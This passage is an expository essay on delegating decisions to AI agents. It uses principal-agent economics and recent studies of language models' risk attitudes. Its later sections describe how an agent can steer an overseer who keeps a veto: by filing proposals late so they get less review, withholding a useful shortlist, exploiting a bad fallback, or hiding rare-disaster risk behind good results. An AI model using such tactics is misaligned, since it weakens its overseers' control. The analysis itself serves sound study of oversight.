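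In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) reached the same conclusion under more general conditions. The overseer should delegate rather than ask the agent for information, so long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In an earlier version, Dessein (2000) found that the gain also depends on her risk aversion, and that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) disputes the finding about vetoes. In his model, a veto can beat delegation even when the bias is small, because it discourages the agent from proposing poor projects.

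In some common situations, delegating is no better than asking the agent for a recommendation. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studied decisions with only two options, such as whether a bank should grant a mortgage. If the agent's bias is small and the overseer has no information of her own, asking and delegating give the same result, because the agent needs only to recommend "accept" or "reject" and the overseer does well to follow. If she does have information, asking is better, because she can combine it with the agent's recommendation. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes another case where asking and delegating give the same result: the agent must first gather the information, and the overseer then always does best to follow the recommendation.

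### An adviser who tells the truth

Unlike the cheap-talk adviser, who says whatever serves her, an obedient agent does not deceive. Suppose the board asks the chief executive how much she would spend if she had its priorities, and she answers truthfully and exactly. The board then spends θ and loses nothing, so advice beats delegation however large her bias is.

A truthful agent may still not give an exact answer. In the example with two ranges, the chief executive truthfully says "high" or "low" but keeps the figure to herself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. A suspicious board can do well against such an adviser by treating every vague answer as the lowest amount that answer allows, so that "somewhere above $300,000" gets her only $300,000. If she knows that $600,000 is right, she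 will prefer to say so, because anything vaguer gets her less. But this works only if the board knows whether she favors a higher or lower amount and that she has the figure.

An overseer can also easily correct a known, constant bias if the agent doesn't anticipate the correction. For example, the chief executive proposes the amount she sincerely thinks best, and the board cuts $100,000 from it to offset her bias.

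If the agent is honest, the overseer can use what it knows without delegating. A better reason to delegate is to save time. The chief executive makes many small choices a year, but the board meets only four times. She also has to be able to work out what the board's priorities imply, separately from her own, which is harder when choosing between two nurses than when deciding on a sum of money.

### A bias the overseer doesn't know

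If the bias varies from case to case, or the board is unsure of it, the expected loss from delegating is the average of *b*², not the square of the average bias. Suppose the board thinks the chief executive is equally likely to share its aims or to overspend by $400,000. Her average bias is 0.2, and a known bias of that size would produce a loss of 0.040. But the expected loss is 0.080, which is barely better than guessing. An overseer who judges an unfamiliar agent by its average bias will therefore delegate too readily.

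If the overseer doesn't know the direction of the agent's bias, asking for advice can work better than delegating. Ottaviani considers an agent who is equally likely to want *b* more or *b* less than the overseer. With *b* = 0.2, when the agent names $500,000, the right amount is as likely to be $300,000 as $700,000, so the board's best choice is to spend the amount named. The board overrides the agent only to keep spending between $200,000 and $800,000. The loss is then 0.029 from asking and 0.040 from delegating. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) likewise found in *Communication Breakdown* that an overseer who is unsure of an expert's bias may do better to keep the decision and ask for advice.

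The rule for delegating rather than guessing still holds despite all this, provided the overseer uses the average of *b*², but Dessein's case for delegating rather than asking doesn't always hold.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model an overseer who is unsure of an agent's beliefs, values, and *reach*, the range of problems and options it can take on. They begin with a demanding case, in which the overseer would willingly hand the agent any decision.

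If the agent shares her values and differs only in its beliefs, she should do this exactly when she has *total trust* in it, a result that Herrmann and colleagues take from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and others. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent's estimate of some quantity *X* is at least *t*, her own estimate becomes at least *t* as well:

E[*X* | the agent's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

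This must hold for every quantity *X* and every number *t*.

An agent can be worth using even if it isn't certain. Suppose the overseer thinks a new road has a 50% chance of opening this year. The agent will put the chance at 80% if the road is going to open and at 10% if it isn't. Its forecast is always closer to the truth than hers, so she should let it place any bet on whether the road opens.

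But a single kind of overconfidence is enough to rule out total trust. Suppose a clinic is worth funding only if it will treat at least 2,000 patients a year. The overseer has noticed that when the agent forecasts 2,000 or more, the clinics treat 1,500 on average. The agent will fund all these clinics, because it shares her values and believes its forecasts, but she would do better to fund none of them. She may still trust the agent about roads and nurses, but she can no longer let it make every decision.

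When values may differ too, the condition comes close to complete agreement. Herrmann and colleagues consider an overseer who learns exactly what the agent believes and values, and revises her own opinions accordingly. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every decision only if, whenever she then prefers one option to another, the agent does too. The agent may still know far more than she did before learning its beliefs.

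The proof requires only one disagreement. Suppose the overseer would still prefer a village clinic to a town clinic after learning everything about the agent, and the agent would choose the town. We can then construct a decision that offers this choice only if the agent has those beliefs and values, and otherwise leads to the same result whichever option the agent picks. Delegating that decision can only make the overseer worse off. But the argument requires an enormous set of possible decisions, including every combination of the form "do this if it rains and that if it doesn't". Ordinary jobs involve a much smaller set, so the theorem is a reason not to give an agent unlimited authority, but is much less relevant to whether to let it run a clinic.

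Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show how narrowing the agent's job relaxes the condition. The overseer thinks rain is 50% likely. Somebody will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent shares her values but is far too cautious in its forecasts, saying 60% when rain is certain and 40% when there will be none. Both would buy the ticket if it cost less than 40 cents, and neither would if it cost more than 60. At prices in between, the agent buys only when it is going to rain. For a 50-cent ticket, this earns her 25 cents on average, while her own judgement would earn nothing. Whatever the price, she never does worse by delegating than by deciding herself.

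The overseer and the agent still disagree about some bets. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the overseer learns that the agent's forecast is 60%, she will want to buy it and the agent won't. The comparison between delegating and deciding alone also leaves out a third option, asking the agent for advice. If the overseer can get the agent's forecast and decide for herself whether to buy, she does at least as well as by delegating at every price, and better at 90 cents.

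A difference in values can outweigh better information even in a narrow job. In another of their examples, a box is equally likely to hold a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8, and the overseer may open it or leave it shut. If she always opens it, she earns $2.00 on average. The agent first learns one of the amounts that the box does not hold. If it shared her values, it would earn her $2.33 on average. But it is equally likely to value opening the box at $4 more or $3 less than she does. In the first case, it opens every box, which wastes the extra information. In the second, it leaves too many good boxes shut. Delegating earns her $1.92 on average, slightly less than deciding alone.

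### What greater reach changes

In the model with θ and *b*, the board and the chief executive choose from the same amounts, but in practice a capable agent may have different options. A chief executive with friends in the health ministry might get the chance to take over a district hospital, a chance the board would never have had by itself. Herrmann and colleagues give the examples of an AI system that can manipulate people in sophisticated ways and one that draws its owner into high-stakes automated negotiations.

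The overseer then has to compare what she would earn on average from her own choices about the problems she would face with what she would earn on average from the agent's choices about the problems it would face.

Herrmann and colleagues again use boxes to illustrate this. The overseer can reach three boxes, each equally likely to come up. The first is worth $2 on average and the second is worth nothing on average. The third would lose money, so she leaves it shut. She earns about $0.67 per box on average. The agent has the same beliefs and values but can also reach two better boxes, worth $2.50 and $5. If all five are equally likely, delegating earns her $1.90 per box on average. She would still earn more than she would alone if the agent kept a dollar each time. She should delegate even to an agent that tries to make her as badly off as possible, provided that its worst option for her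 is better than the best of her own.

Being able to reach more options can also make an agent not worth using. Suppose the agent can reach one more box, which it likes to open but which costs the overseer $20. If this box makes up more than about 6% of the problems the agent meets, she does better to keep to her own three boxes. She has to estimate that percentage before she delegates, and she may never have seen such a box. She will learn little about it by testing the agent on problems she already knows.

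In the basic model, the agent can benefit the board by at most 0.083, because it can only make up for what the board doesn't know about a fixed set of choices. Reach removes that limit. An agent that adds new choices may benefit the board far more, or do far more damage.

### Many decisions by the same agent

These comparisons also treat each decision separately. If the losses from separate decisions add up, repeating the decision doesn't change the comparison, because the board saves the same amount each time. But sometimes the board cares about the total allocation. It may not mind if one town clinic gets too much, as long as the towns together get about the right amount.

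Suppose the chief executive makes 100 spending decisions of the kind in the model, and the board's loss is the square of the total error. If the board guesses, its errors largely cancel, and its expected loss is 100/12, or about 8.3. If it delegates, the errors all go in the same direction and add up, so the loss is (100*b*)². Delegating is then better only when *b* is below 0.029, a tenth of the threshold for a single decision, so an agent worth using for any one of these decisions may be a bad choice for all 100.

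The overseer can also learn from repeated decisions. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she experiment by sometimes delegating and sometimes deciding for herself, gradually favouring whichever has worked better. In their preliminary simulations, this procedure moved towards the right choice. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It is also a poor guide when harm appears only in the combined results, since each result may look fine on its own.

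### Agents without consistent aims

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, meaning that each picks the option that is best on average by its own values, with outcomes weighted by their probability. They acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks may not behave this way. Such a system's preferences may be circular or change with the context.

The *b*² rule holds without the assumption because it depends only on what the agent does. If the agent's choices miss θ by *b* on average and scatter around that average with variance *s*², the expected loss from delegating is *b*² + *s*². An overseer can estimate *b* and *s*² from past decisions if someone can later establish what the right decisions were.

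An agent's inconsistency is another reason not to delegate every decision to it. Suppose an AI system chooses a town clinic over a village clinic, a village clinic over a mobile one, and a mobile clinic over a town clinic. An overseer with a consistent ranking of the three must disagree with at least one of these choices, and one disagreement is enough to rule out delegating every decision.

The case for delegating a decision rather than asking for advice depends much more heavily on the assumption that the adviser works out how the overseer will react to each possible answer and picks the one that best serves her own aims. If an AI system answers plainly when its overseers ask what they would want if they knew the facts, they don't have this reason to delegate, though they may still do so to save time.

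## What happens when the agent tolerates more or less risk

In the earlier example, the nonprofit's agent and board differed only in risk tolerance. The agent borrowed to build, with equal chances of treating 2,400 patients or none. The board would have rented and treated 1,000 for certain.

Economists describe this difference with a *utility function*, a formula that assigns a number to each possible result. In the standard theory, people pick the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the board's utility from treating *x* patients is √*x*. This function is *concave*, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as *x* grows. The first 1,000 patients add about 32 to the board's utility, and the next 1,000 add only about 13.

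Borrowing gives the board an average utility of half of √2,400, or about 24.5, the same as treating 600 patients for certain. So 600 patients is the board's *certainty equivalent* for the gamble, the sure amount it values exactly as much as the gamble itself. Renting treats 1,000 patients, so the board rents. If the agent's utility is *x*, a straight line, its certainty equivalent is the gamble's average of 1,200 patients, so it borrows.

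The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt gave their names to the usual measure of how concave a utility function *u* is:

−*u*″(*x*) / *u*′(*x*)

Here *u*′ is the slope of the curve and *u*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Doubling every utility would change nobody's choices, and dividing by the slope ensures that it doesn't change the measure either. Multiplying the measure by *x* gives *relative risk aversion*, usually written γ, which suits gambles over a percentage of what someone owns. It is 0 for a straight line and ½ for √*x*. Anyone with a constant γ above about 0.2 would rent the building.

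Suppose someone faces an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of their wealth. To avoid this gamble, they would give up 0.5% of their wealth if their γ is 1, 1.5% if it is 3, and about 4% if it is 9. For small gambles, this share is roughly ½γ times the variance.

Not everyone accepts this theory's claim that disliking risk is the same thing as valuing each extra patient less than the last. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) treat people's risk aversion as a departure from maximising expected utility, and ask whether an AI agent acting for a risk-averse user should share that aversion. On either view, γ is a convenient way to compare two parties' choices.

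### Too bold and too cautious

Suppose the nonprofit keeps a reserve of $10 million in safe bonds and could move some of it into a risky project. The project returns 6 percentage points a year more than the bonds on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20%. The variance is 0.2², or 0.04. If the nonprofit puts a share *w* of the reserve into the project, the certainty equivalent of the extra return is approximately

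0.06*w* − ½γ × 0.04 × *w*²

This is highest when *w* equals the extra return divided by γ times the variance. A board with a γ of 3 therefore wants half the reserve in the project, which is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 1.5% a year, or $150,000. The table shows what happens if the board leaves the choice to an agent with a different γ. An agent that invests more than 100% borrows the difference at the safe rate.

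| Agent's γ | Share in the project | Yearly worth to the agent | Yearly worth to a board with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150% | 4.5% | −4.5% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 25% | 0.75% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 17% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

An agent with a γ of 1, which tolerates more risk than the board, would honestly recommend a plan that it values at 4.5% a year but that the board would pay 4.5% a year to avoid. An agent with a γ of 9, which tolerates less risk than the board, wastes nearly half of the project's potential value but still leaves the board better off than it would be with bonds alone.

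The loss grows with the square of the error, as it did in the model of spending on the towns. The bold agent misses the board's preferred share by 100 percentage points and the cautious one by 33, so the bold agent costs the board nine times as much, about $600,000 a year compared with $67,000. An agent twice as risk-averse as the board still delivers three quarters of the possible benefit, while an agent half as risk-averse delivers none. If the board knew only that its agent had a γ of either 1 or 9, it should delegate only if the chance of getting the bold agent was below about 16%, and otherwise keep to bonds.

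This lopsidedness depends on having a safe alternative. The cautious agent can't do much harm because money it doesn't invest stays in bonds. A health ministry that holds back a vaccine in an epidemic, or a surgeon who won't operate on a burst appendix, has no such alternative, so too much caution can be as damaging as too much boldness.

### Why good results prove little

An overseer who judges the agent by results may take years to notice that it is too bold, because the bold choice usually looks better for a long time. Suppose the project's yearly returns follow a bell curve and the agent keeps the same share invested throughout. After ten years, the agent that invests 150% has a 62% chance of having a larger reserve than the board's own choice would have produced. It also has an 11% chance of having less than half of what the bonds alone would have produced, compared with about 0.1% under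 the board's choice.

The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to see. Suppose an agent earns an extra 3 percentage points a year by accepting a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, for instance by insuring other people against earthquakes. About 90% of such agents (0.99¹⁰) will survive a decade and look successful, with funds about a third larger than those of careful agents. If an overseer then ranks fifty of these agents alongside fifty careful ones, the roughly 45 surviving risk-takers will fill the top places, so promoting the best performers would put risk-takers in charge.

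Ten years without a failure should barely change the overseer's mind. If the overseer initially thought the agent was equally likely to be careful or to be running the 1% annual risk, it should now put the chance that the agent is careful at 52.5%. It would take about 300 years for the share of risk-taking agents without a failure to fall below one in twenty.

An overseer can gather evidence faster when an agent does many separate jobs. If a thousand copies of an AI system each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the risks were independent, about ten would fail. But if the same event, such as a market crash, would make every copy fail, watching a thousand copies through a year without that event would tell the overseer no more than watching one. Copies can also affect one another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that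 when many delegated choices are made in one market, a model's attitude to risk affects how the whole market allocates resources.

The board can see on the first day, before there are any results, that the agent has invested 150% of the reserve, and it can ask what would happen if the project failed. This is a better check than the agent's record, but it only works if both sides have thought of the danger.

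### Boldness and optimism

An overseer who sees only the 150% share can't conclude that the agent has a γ of 1, because the agent may instead be more optimistic about the project. An agent with the board's γ of 3 would invest the same share if it believed that the project returned 18 percentage points more than bonds, or that its volatility was about 12%.

The distinction between optimism and risk tolerance matters because evidence can correct a forecast but not a tolerance. An honest agent can help by stating its forecasts separately from its recommendation. The overseer can also offer the agent gambles with known odds, so that its choices reflect its risk tolerance and not its optimism. Or the overseer can compare forecasts with results, since an optimist's projects fall short of its forecasts on average, while those of a merely bold agent match its forecasts on average but vary more. This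 last test is slow, because with a volatility of 20%, it takes about eleven years of returns to show with reasonable confidence that an agent who expected 18% should have expected 6%.

### Managers who fly planes and managers who play safe

A similar problem arises with bold chief executives. In an interview with SmartBrief, the finance researcher Matthew Cain distinguished overconfident chief executives, who have too much faith in their own abilities, from those who like taking risks. To find the risk-takers, Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, looked for chief executives with private pilot licences. Flying a small plane suggests a taste for risk unrelated to the company or its pay scheme.

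Companies led by pilots had more volatile share returns, even after Cain and McKeon accounted for pay that rewards risk-taking. The extra risk came partly from borrowing and acquisitions. An earlier version of the study, described in Notre Dame Business' *Flying CEOs*, compared 179 pilots with more than 2,900 other chief executives. At the median, the pilots' companies had about 15% higher leverage (debt relative to the size of the company) and were 1.34 times as likely to buy other companies.

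The pilots' acquisitions also tended to turn out better than those of other chief executives. That is some evidence that they were bold and not just optimistic, because buyers who overrate their targets tend to overpay. It is weaker evidence that they changed their companies, since boards may have picked bold people to carry out bold plans.

Managers can also be too cautious for their shareholders. Todd Gormley, a finance professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that avoiding risks that would create value is a less obvious way for managers to fail shareholders than shirking or enriching themselves. In *Playing it Safe?*, Gormley and Matsa (2014) studied what managers did after US states passed laws that made takeovers harder. These laws gave managers more room to follow their own preferences, because the threat of a takeover puts pressure on those who waste a company's opportunities.

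The companies' share prices became less volatile and their cash holdings grew. Their acquisitions in other lines of business rose by more than a quarter compared with unaffected companies in the same state and industry. The managers bought "cash cows", businesses with a dependable income, and the buyers' share prices tended to fall when they announced the deals. In the published version, Gormley and Matsa (2016) describe such actions as destroying value to reduce the risk of distress.

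The laws' effect on risk-taking is hard to isolate. How much protection a company gained also depended on its existing defences, other state laws and court decisions, and some of these may have affected risk-taking directly.

If the finding holds, the managers needn't have been unusually risk-averse. The acquisitions were concentrated in companies with a higher risk of distress, younger chief executives and more shares in the hands of insiders, where managers had the most to lose. Suppose a company can take an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of its value, and everyone has a γ of 3. To avoid the gamble, a manager with half her wealth in the company would give up 0.75% of her stake, while a shareholder with 1% of his wealth in it would give up only 0.015% of his. Paying managers in shares, which is meant to align their interests with shareholders', can therefore make them more cautious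 than shareholders would like.

The two studies also show that an overseer can't judge an agent's risk-taking by the type of action it takes. The pilots and the protected managers both made more acquisitions, but the pilots' companies became riskier and the protected managers' companies became safer.

### Risk attitudes measured in AI models

An AI agent has no savings in the company or career to protect, so its attitude to risk has to come from its training and instructions. Buchanan and Foster measured how twelve models handle risk when their instructions don't specify how much to take. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, along with open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model received pairs of portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter.

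Buchanan and Foster summarised the choices with the formula

value = average return − β × (variance + average return²)

where returns are in per cent and a higher β means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Offered a choice between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen would tend to take the riskier portfolio by this formula, and Ministral and GPT-4o the safer one.

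For modest returns, relative risk aversion (γ) is about 200 times β, so the models' γ ran from about 0.6 to 2.3. All of them were less risk-averse than the nonprofit's board, whose γ is 3. Eight of the twelve had a β of 0.005 or less, which corresponds to a γ of about 1 or less. If such a model managed the $10 million reserve with the same risk aversion and could borrow freely, the board would do better to leave everything in bonds. An overseer therefore can't judge whether a model is risk-averse enough just from hearing it described as "risk-averse".

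These estimates cover only choices between portfolios, which the models made without reasoning first. Details of the question that should have been irrelevant also affected the answers. Given two identical portfolios, most models leaned towards one label, usually the first, so Buchanan and Foster asked every question in both orders and corrected for the difference. Adding a third, plainly worse portfolio changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two to the other. However, the models never favoured a portfolio with both a lower return and more risk, and they seldom preferred portfolio A to B, B to C and C to A.

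Because Buchanan and Foster stated the odds, differences in forecasting could not explain the choices. Real tasks seldom come with stated odds. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's estimate of the danger in a situation from its response to that danger. They tested 100 people and six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) on three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, sorting patients by urgency, and investing in a shifting market.

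Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which Sun and colleagues placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They then compared participants at the same level of perceived danger. On this measure, a model would count as risk-tolerant if it chose boldly despite seeing great danger, but not if it did so because it saw little. The models fell within a narrow band, while the people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. An overseer near either end of the human range might find that none of these six models shares their attitude to risk.

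The method assumes that the models' ratings fairly report what guided their choices. In the drone task, the models gave their ratings only after the flight, so the ratings may partly reflect how the flight went.

### What training and instructions change

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, suggest that training meant to make models safe also makes them cautious. They first gave 50 models five standard tests of risk attitude, a hundred times each. In one test, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it. It has a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet earns about 15 cents on average, so someone indifferent to risk would bet all $10. Some models consistently did so, and others bet nothing. Models that ranked as safer on an outside leaderboard tended to be more risk-averse, but in the two tests the researchers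 highlight, safety ranking explained only about 9% of the differences in risk attitude between models.

To test for cause and effect, Ouyang and colleagues gave a small amount of extra training on harmless, helpful and honest answers to five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the results for Mistral, which started with the least alignment training.

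| Test | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in shares instead of bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, though five models is a small sample. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on the ethical questions, hardly changed on either measure, while Mistral changed a great deal on both.

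The extra training may also have altered more than Mistral's tolerance for risk. Its score on a sentiment-recognition test dropped from 70% to 17%, while the other models' scores stayed about the same. When Ouyang and colleagues had it read companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company would raise its investment, its average answer fell from 0.124 to 0.001, on a scale where 0 means no change or no information. A forecaster's attitude to risk shouldn't affect predictions of what somebody else will do. Mistral's answers may have become more pessimistic, or just more noncommittal. Versions trained for only one of the three aims, such as honesty, predicted investment better than the original.

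Ouyang and colleagues conclude that prompts can't easily undo the caution that comes from alignment training. After training on all three aims, Mistral bet nothing even when they told it to love risk. But the version trained only for harmlessness bet $9.00 under the same instruction, more than the original model's $8.16. So alignment training doesn't always stop a model from following such instructions, and the refusal to bet may be a side effect of heavy training on a small set of examples.

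Other models' risk tolerance was easy to change, at least as measured by a questionnaire. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question risk-tolerance test that financial planners use with clients. When asked neutrally, all six scored as having average risk tolerance. The instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored two and four points lower, respectively, than the versions without that training, which fits the idea that such training adds some caution. Prompts had a far larger effect. The instruction-trained Llama scored 42 when told to be aggressive and 15 when told to be careful, and Qwen scored 45 and 16.

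A prompt like this doesn't specify how bold the model should be. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to give models a precise attitude to risk by showing them up to 40 examples of choices made according to a particular utility function. This failed, and adding more examples didn't help, but further training on such choices worked much better. With the more effective of two training methods, the models made the target choice in 85% to 98% of new gambles, depending on the model and the target. Buchanan and Foster likewise trained a version of Llama to have a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.0046.

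The trained attitude spread unevenly, however. Wang and colleagues gave some of these models a questionnaire about risks to money, health, leisure, ethics and social life. The models' answers differed most on money, the subject of the training gambles, and much less in the other areas. The model trained to seek risk most strongly also rated risky situations as less dangerous than the others did. It therefore appeared more optimistic as well as more willing to take risks, even though the training gambles stated their odds and so gave it no reason to revise its view of the world.

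Some models may also lack a stable attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues tried many kinds of utility function on each model's choices between two gambles. The best one predicted 94% of the instruction-trained Llama's choices, but only 60% of the choices made by a model trained to reason at length. Guessing would have got about half right. A single γ would therefore be a poor predictor of the second model's future choices.

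### Acting for a particular person

If overseers describe themselves and tell the agent to act accordingly, it may judge their risk tolerance by their gender or age. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B with descriptions of 400 imaginary people of different ages and occupations. When asked to classify each person's attitude to risk, Llama called 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving. When asked how much of $10 each person would put into shares, it gave an average of $6.33 for men and $5.11 for women, and less for people over 50 than for people in their twenties.

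Liu and colleagues then had the models play each person in a series of choices between a gamble and various sure amounts, to find the gamble's certainty equivalent, and the differences disappeared. In the curve they fitted to these choices, the value of winning *x* dollars is *x* to the power α, so an α below 1 means risk aversion over gains. Llama's α was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. Taken by itself, this curve makes an even chance of $100 worth about $57 for certain, so Llama was mildly risk-seeking on behalf of everyone, including the women, nearly all of whom it had labelled risk-averse. It also gave losses about half the weight of equal gains, whereas people typically give them about twice the weight.

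Even the successes in the simpler tasks may partly reflect stereotypes. In many studies, women are more cautious than men on average, but an individual woman who told the model about herself might be nothing like that average. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that further training improved the match in how models treat losses.

These were small models, and larger ones may stick to a role more consistently. But a model that correctly describes its overseer as cautious may still gamble on the overseer's behalf.

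### From answers to conduct

Most of these tests ask a model about hypothetical money and treat its reply as its choice. Ouyang and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves generally agreed with their choices in the other tests. Models that called themselves risk-loving bet more of the $10, and models that called themselves risk-averse chose safer gambles and investments. But the bets were also one-line questions, so this shows only that models answer different questions consistently. They may still act differently in a long task. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that what models say they prefer often differs from what they do.

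*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same internal features control both what a model says about its risk-taking and how it behaves. The researchers studied four open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B) using *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it works. They applied the same pattern while a model filled in questionnaires and while it played two games from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards for points and risks hitting a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst.

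Patterns derived from descriptions of a risk-taking person clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not clearly change how the models played in any of 40 tests. Patterns derived from a model's own bold and cautious moves changed play in all 16 tests but had little effect on the answers. A pattern taken from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game. Combining the two kinds of pattern could make a model describe itself as cautious while it played boldly, or the opposite.

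This is consistent with the agreement that Ouyang and colleagues found. Answers can help tell models apart, because the same training may have shaped both the answers and the choices. But if an overseer tries to make a particular model more careful and checks with a questionnaire, the model's answers could improve markedly without its conduct improving at all.

Testing the model on tasks closer to its real work is safer, although even then its behavior in one job may not predict its behavior in another. The tasks that Sun and colleagues used are among the closest to agents' work, because the model receives new information step by step and then has to act on it. Five of the six models kept almost the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, across tasks involving drones, patients and investments. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most cautious of all with patients and investments but the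 most aggressive with the drone.

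## How an agent steers decisions that the overseer still makes

An overseer who worries about an agent's values or risk tolerance can keep the final say. The nonprofit's board could require its chief executive to get approval for every new clinic, loan and grant. The board could then reject any proposal it recognised as a mistake, but it would still rely on her to find the options, describe them and recommend one.

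### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective influence over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, for example, but the directors may do what the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

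In one model, an overseer can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and at least one would be a disaster, so nobody picks at random. The overseer learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the overseer learns this, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns it, the agent recommends its own favourite, and she approves because that project is better for her, on average, than doing nothing, and any other might be a disaster. If neither learns it, the overseer does nothing.

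The agent's preferred option is therefore chosen with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the overseer learns the facts in 10% of cases (*E* = 0.1) and the agent in 90% (*e* = 0.9), the agent gets its preferred option in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, even though the overseer could have vetoed it each time.

She doesn't always lose out in these cases, because she and the agent may favour the same project. Let α be the average share of her best project's value that she gets from the agent's favourite, and suppose it is 60%. If she keeps the right to decide, she gets *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α, or about 59% of the best possible value. If she gives that right away, the agent picks its favourite whenever it knows the facts and follows her suggestion when only she does, and she gets 55%. Keeping the right to decide therefore gains her only about four percentage points. If she kept it and learned the facts in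 half of all cases, she would get 77%.

Learning the facts takes effort, however, and an agent has less reason to make that effort if it expects the overseer to overrule it. The agent's reward for studying the projects is proportional to 1 − *E*, so an overseer who raises *E* from 10% to 50% cuts the reward by almost half. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company can gain by giving its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because the subordinates then know that their ideas may be adopted. This argument is about people who dislike wasted work. If an AI system studies every proposal equally hard whether or not anyone will follow its advice, its overseer doesn't have this reason to supervise less.

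Deadlines also give the agent real authority. When a decision is urgent, the overseer does best to review the proposal only briefly before approving it. An agent that expects her to disagree may therefore gain by submitting its proposal late, though she might learn to treat lateness as a warning.

The agent may also know things that would make the overseer's own investigation easier, such as which three of twenty projects are worth studying. In the model, it gains by telling her only if her favourite project is worth at least a fraction *e* of what its own favourite is worth to it. An agent that learns the facts 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9) will therefore share its shortlist only if her favourite is worth at least 90% as much to it as its own. This means a well-informed agent has less reason to help its overseer become informed. An obedient agent would hand over the shortlist if she asked,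 but she has to know it exists to ask for it.

The overseer's right to refuse a proposal is most useful when some of the options the agent might prefer would harm her. She can then withhold approval until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that its proposal isn't harmful.

### Who writes the proposal

An overseer can also lose control when she knows all the facts. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which only one side may make proposals. Suppose an overseer wants a budget of 100, the current budget is 60, and only the agent may propose a change. The agent wants as much as it can get. The overseer dislikes overspending and underspending equally, so she prefers any budget between 60 and 140 to the current one. The agent proposes slightly less than 140, and she accepts, although she is barely better off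 than if she had refused.

The outcome depends on the fallback, which is the budget that applies if she refuses.

| Fallback budget | Budget the agent obtains |
|---|---|
| 0 | just under 200 |
| 60 | just under 140 |
| 90 | just under 110 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 |

A worse fallback gives the agent more leverage. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on its replacement, even though its condition has no bearing on how big the new one should be. They also warn about zero-base budgeting, which would make legislators review each government programme as if its budget started from nothing. This reform was meant to save money, but agencies that ran essential programmes might get larger budgets, because no legislator would want those programmes to close.

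An agent with more modest aims may be harder for its overseer to restrain. Suppose the overseer wants a budget of 100 and the agent wants 110. Whenever the fallback is below 90, the agent can get exactly 110, the same budget it would have chosen if she had delegated the decision. Her veto makes a difference only if the agent wants far more than she does, or if the fallback is already close to what she wants.

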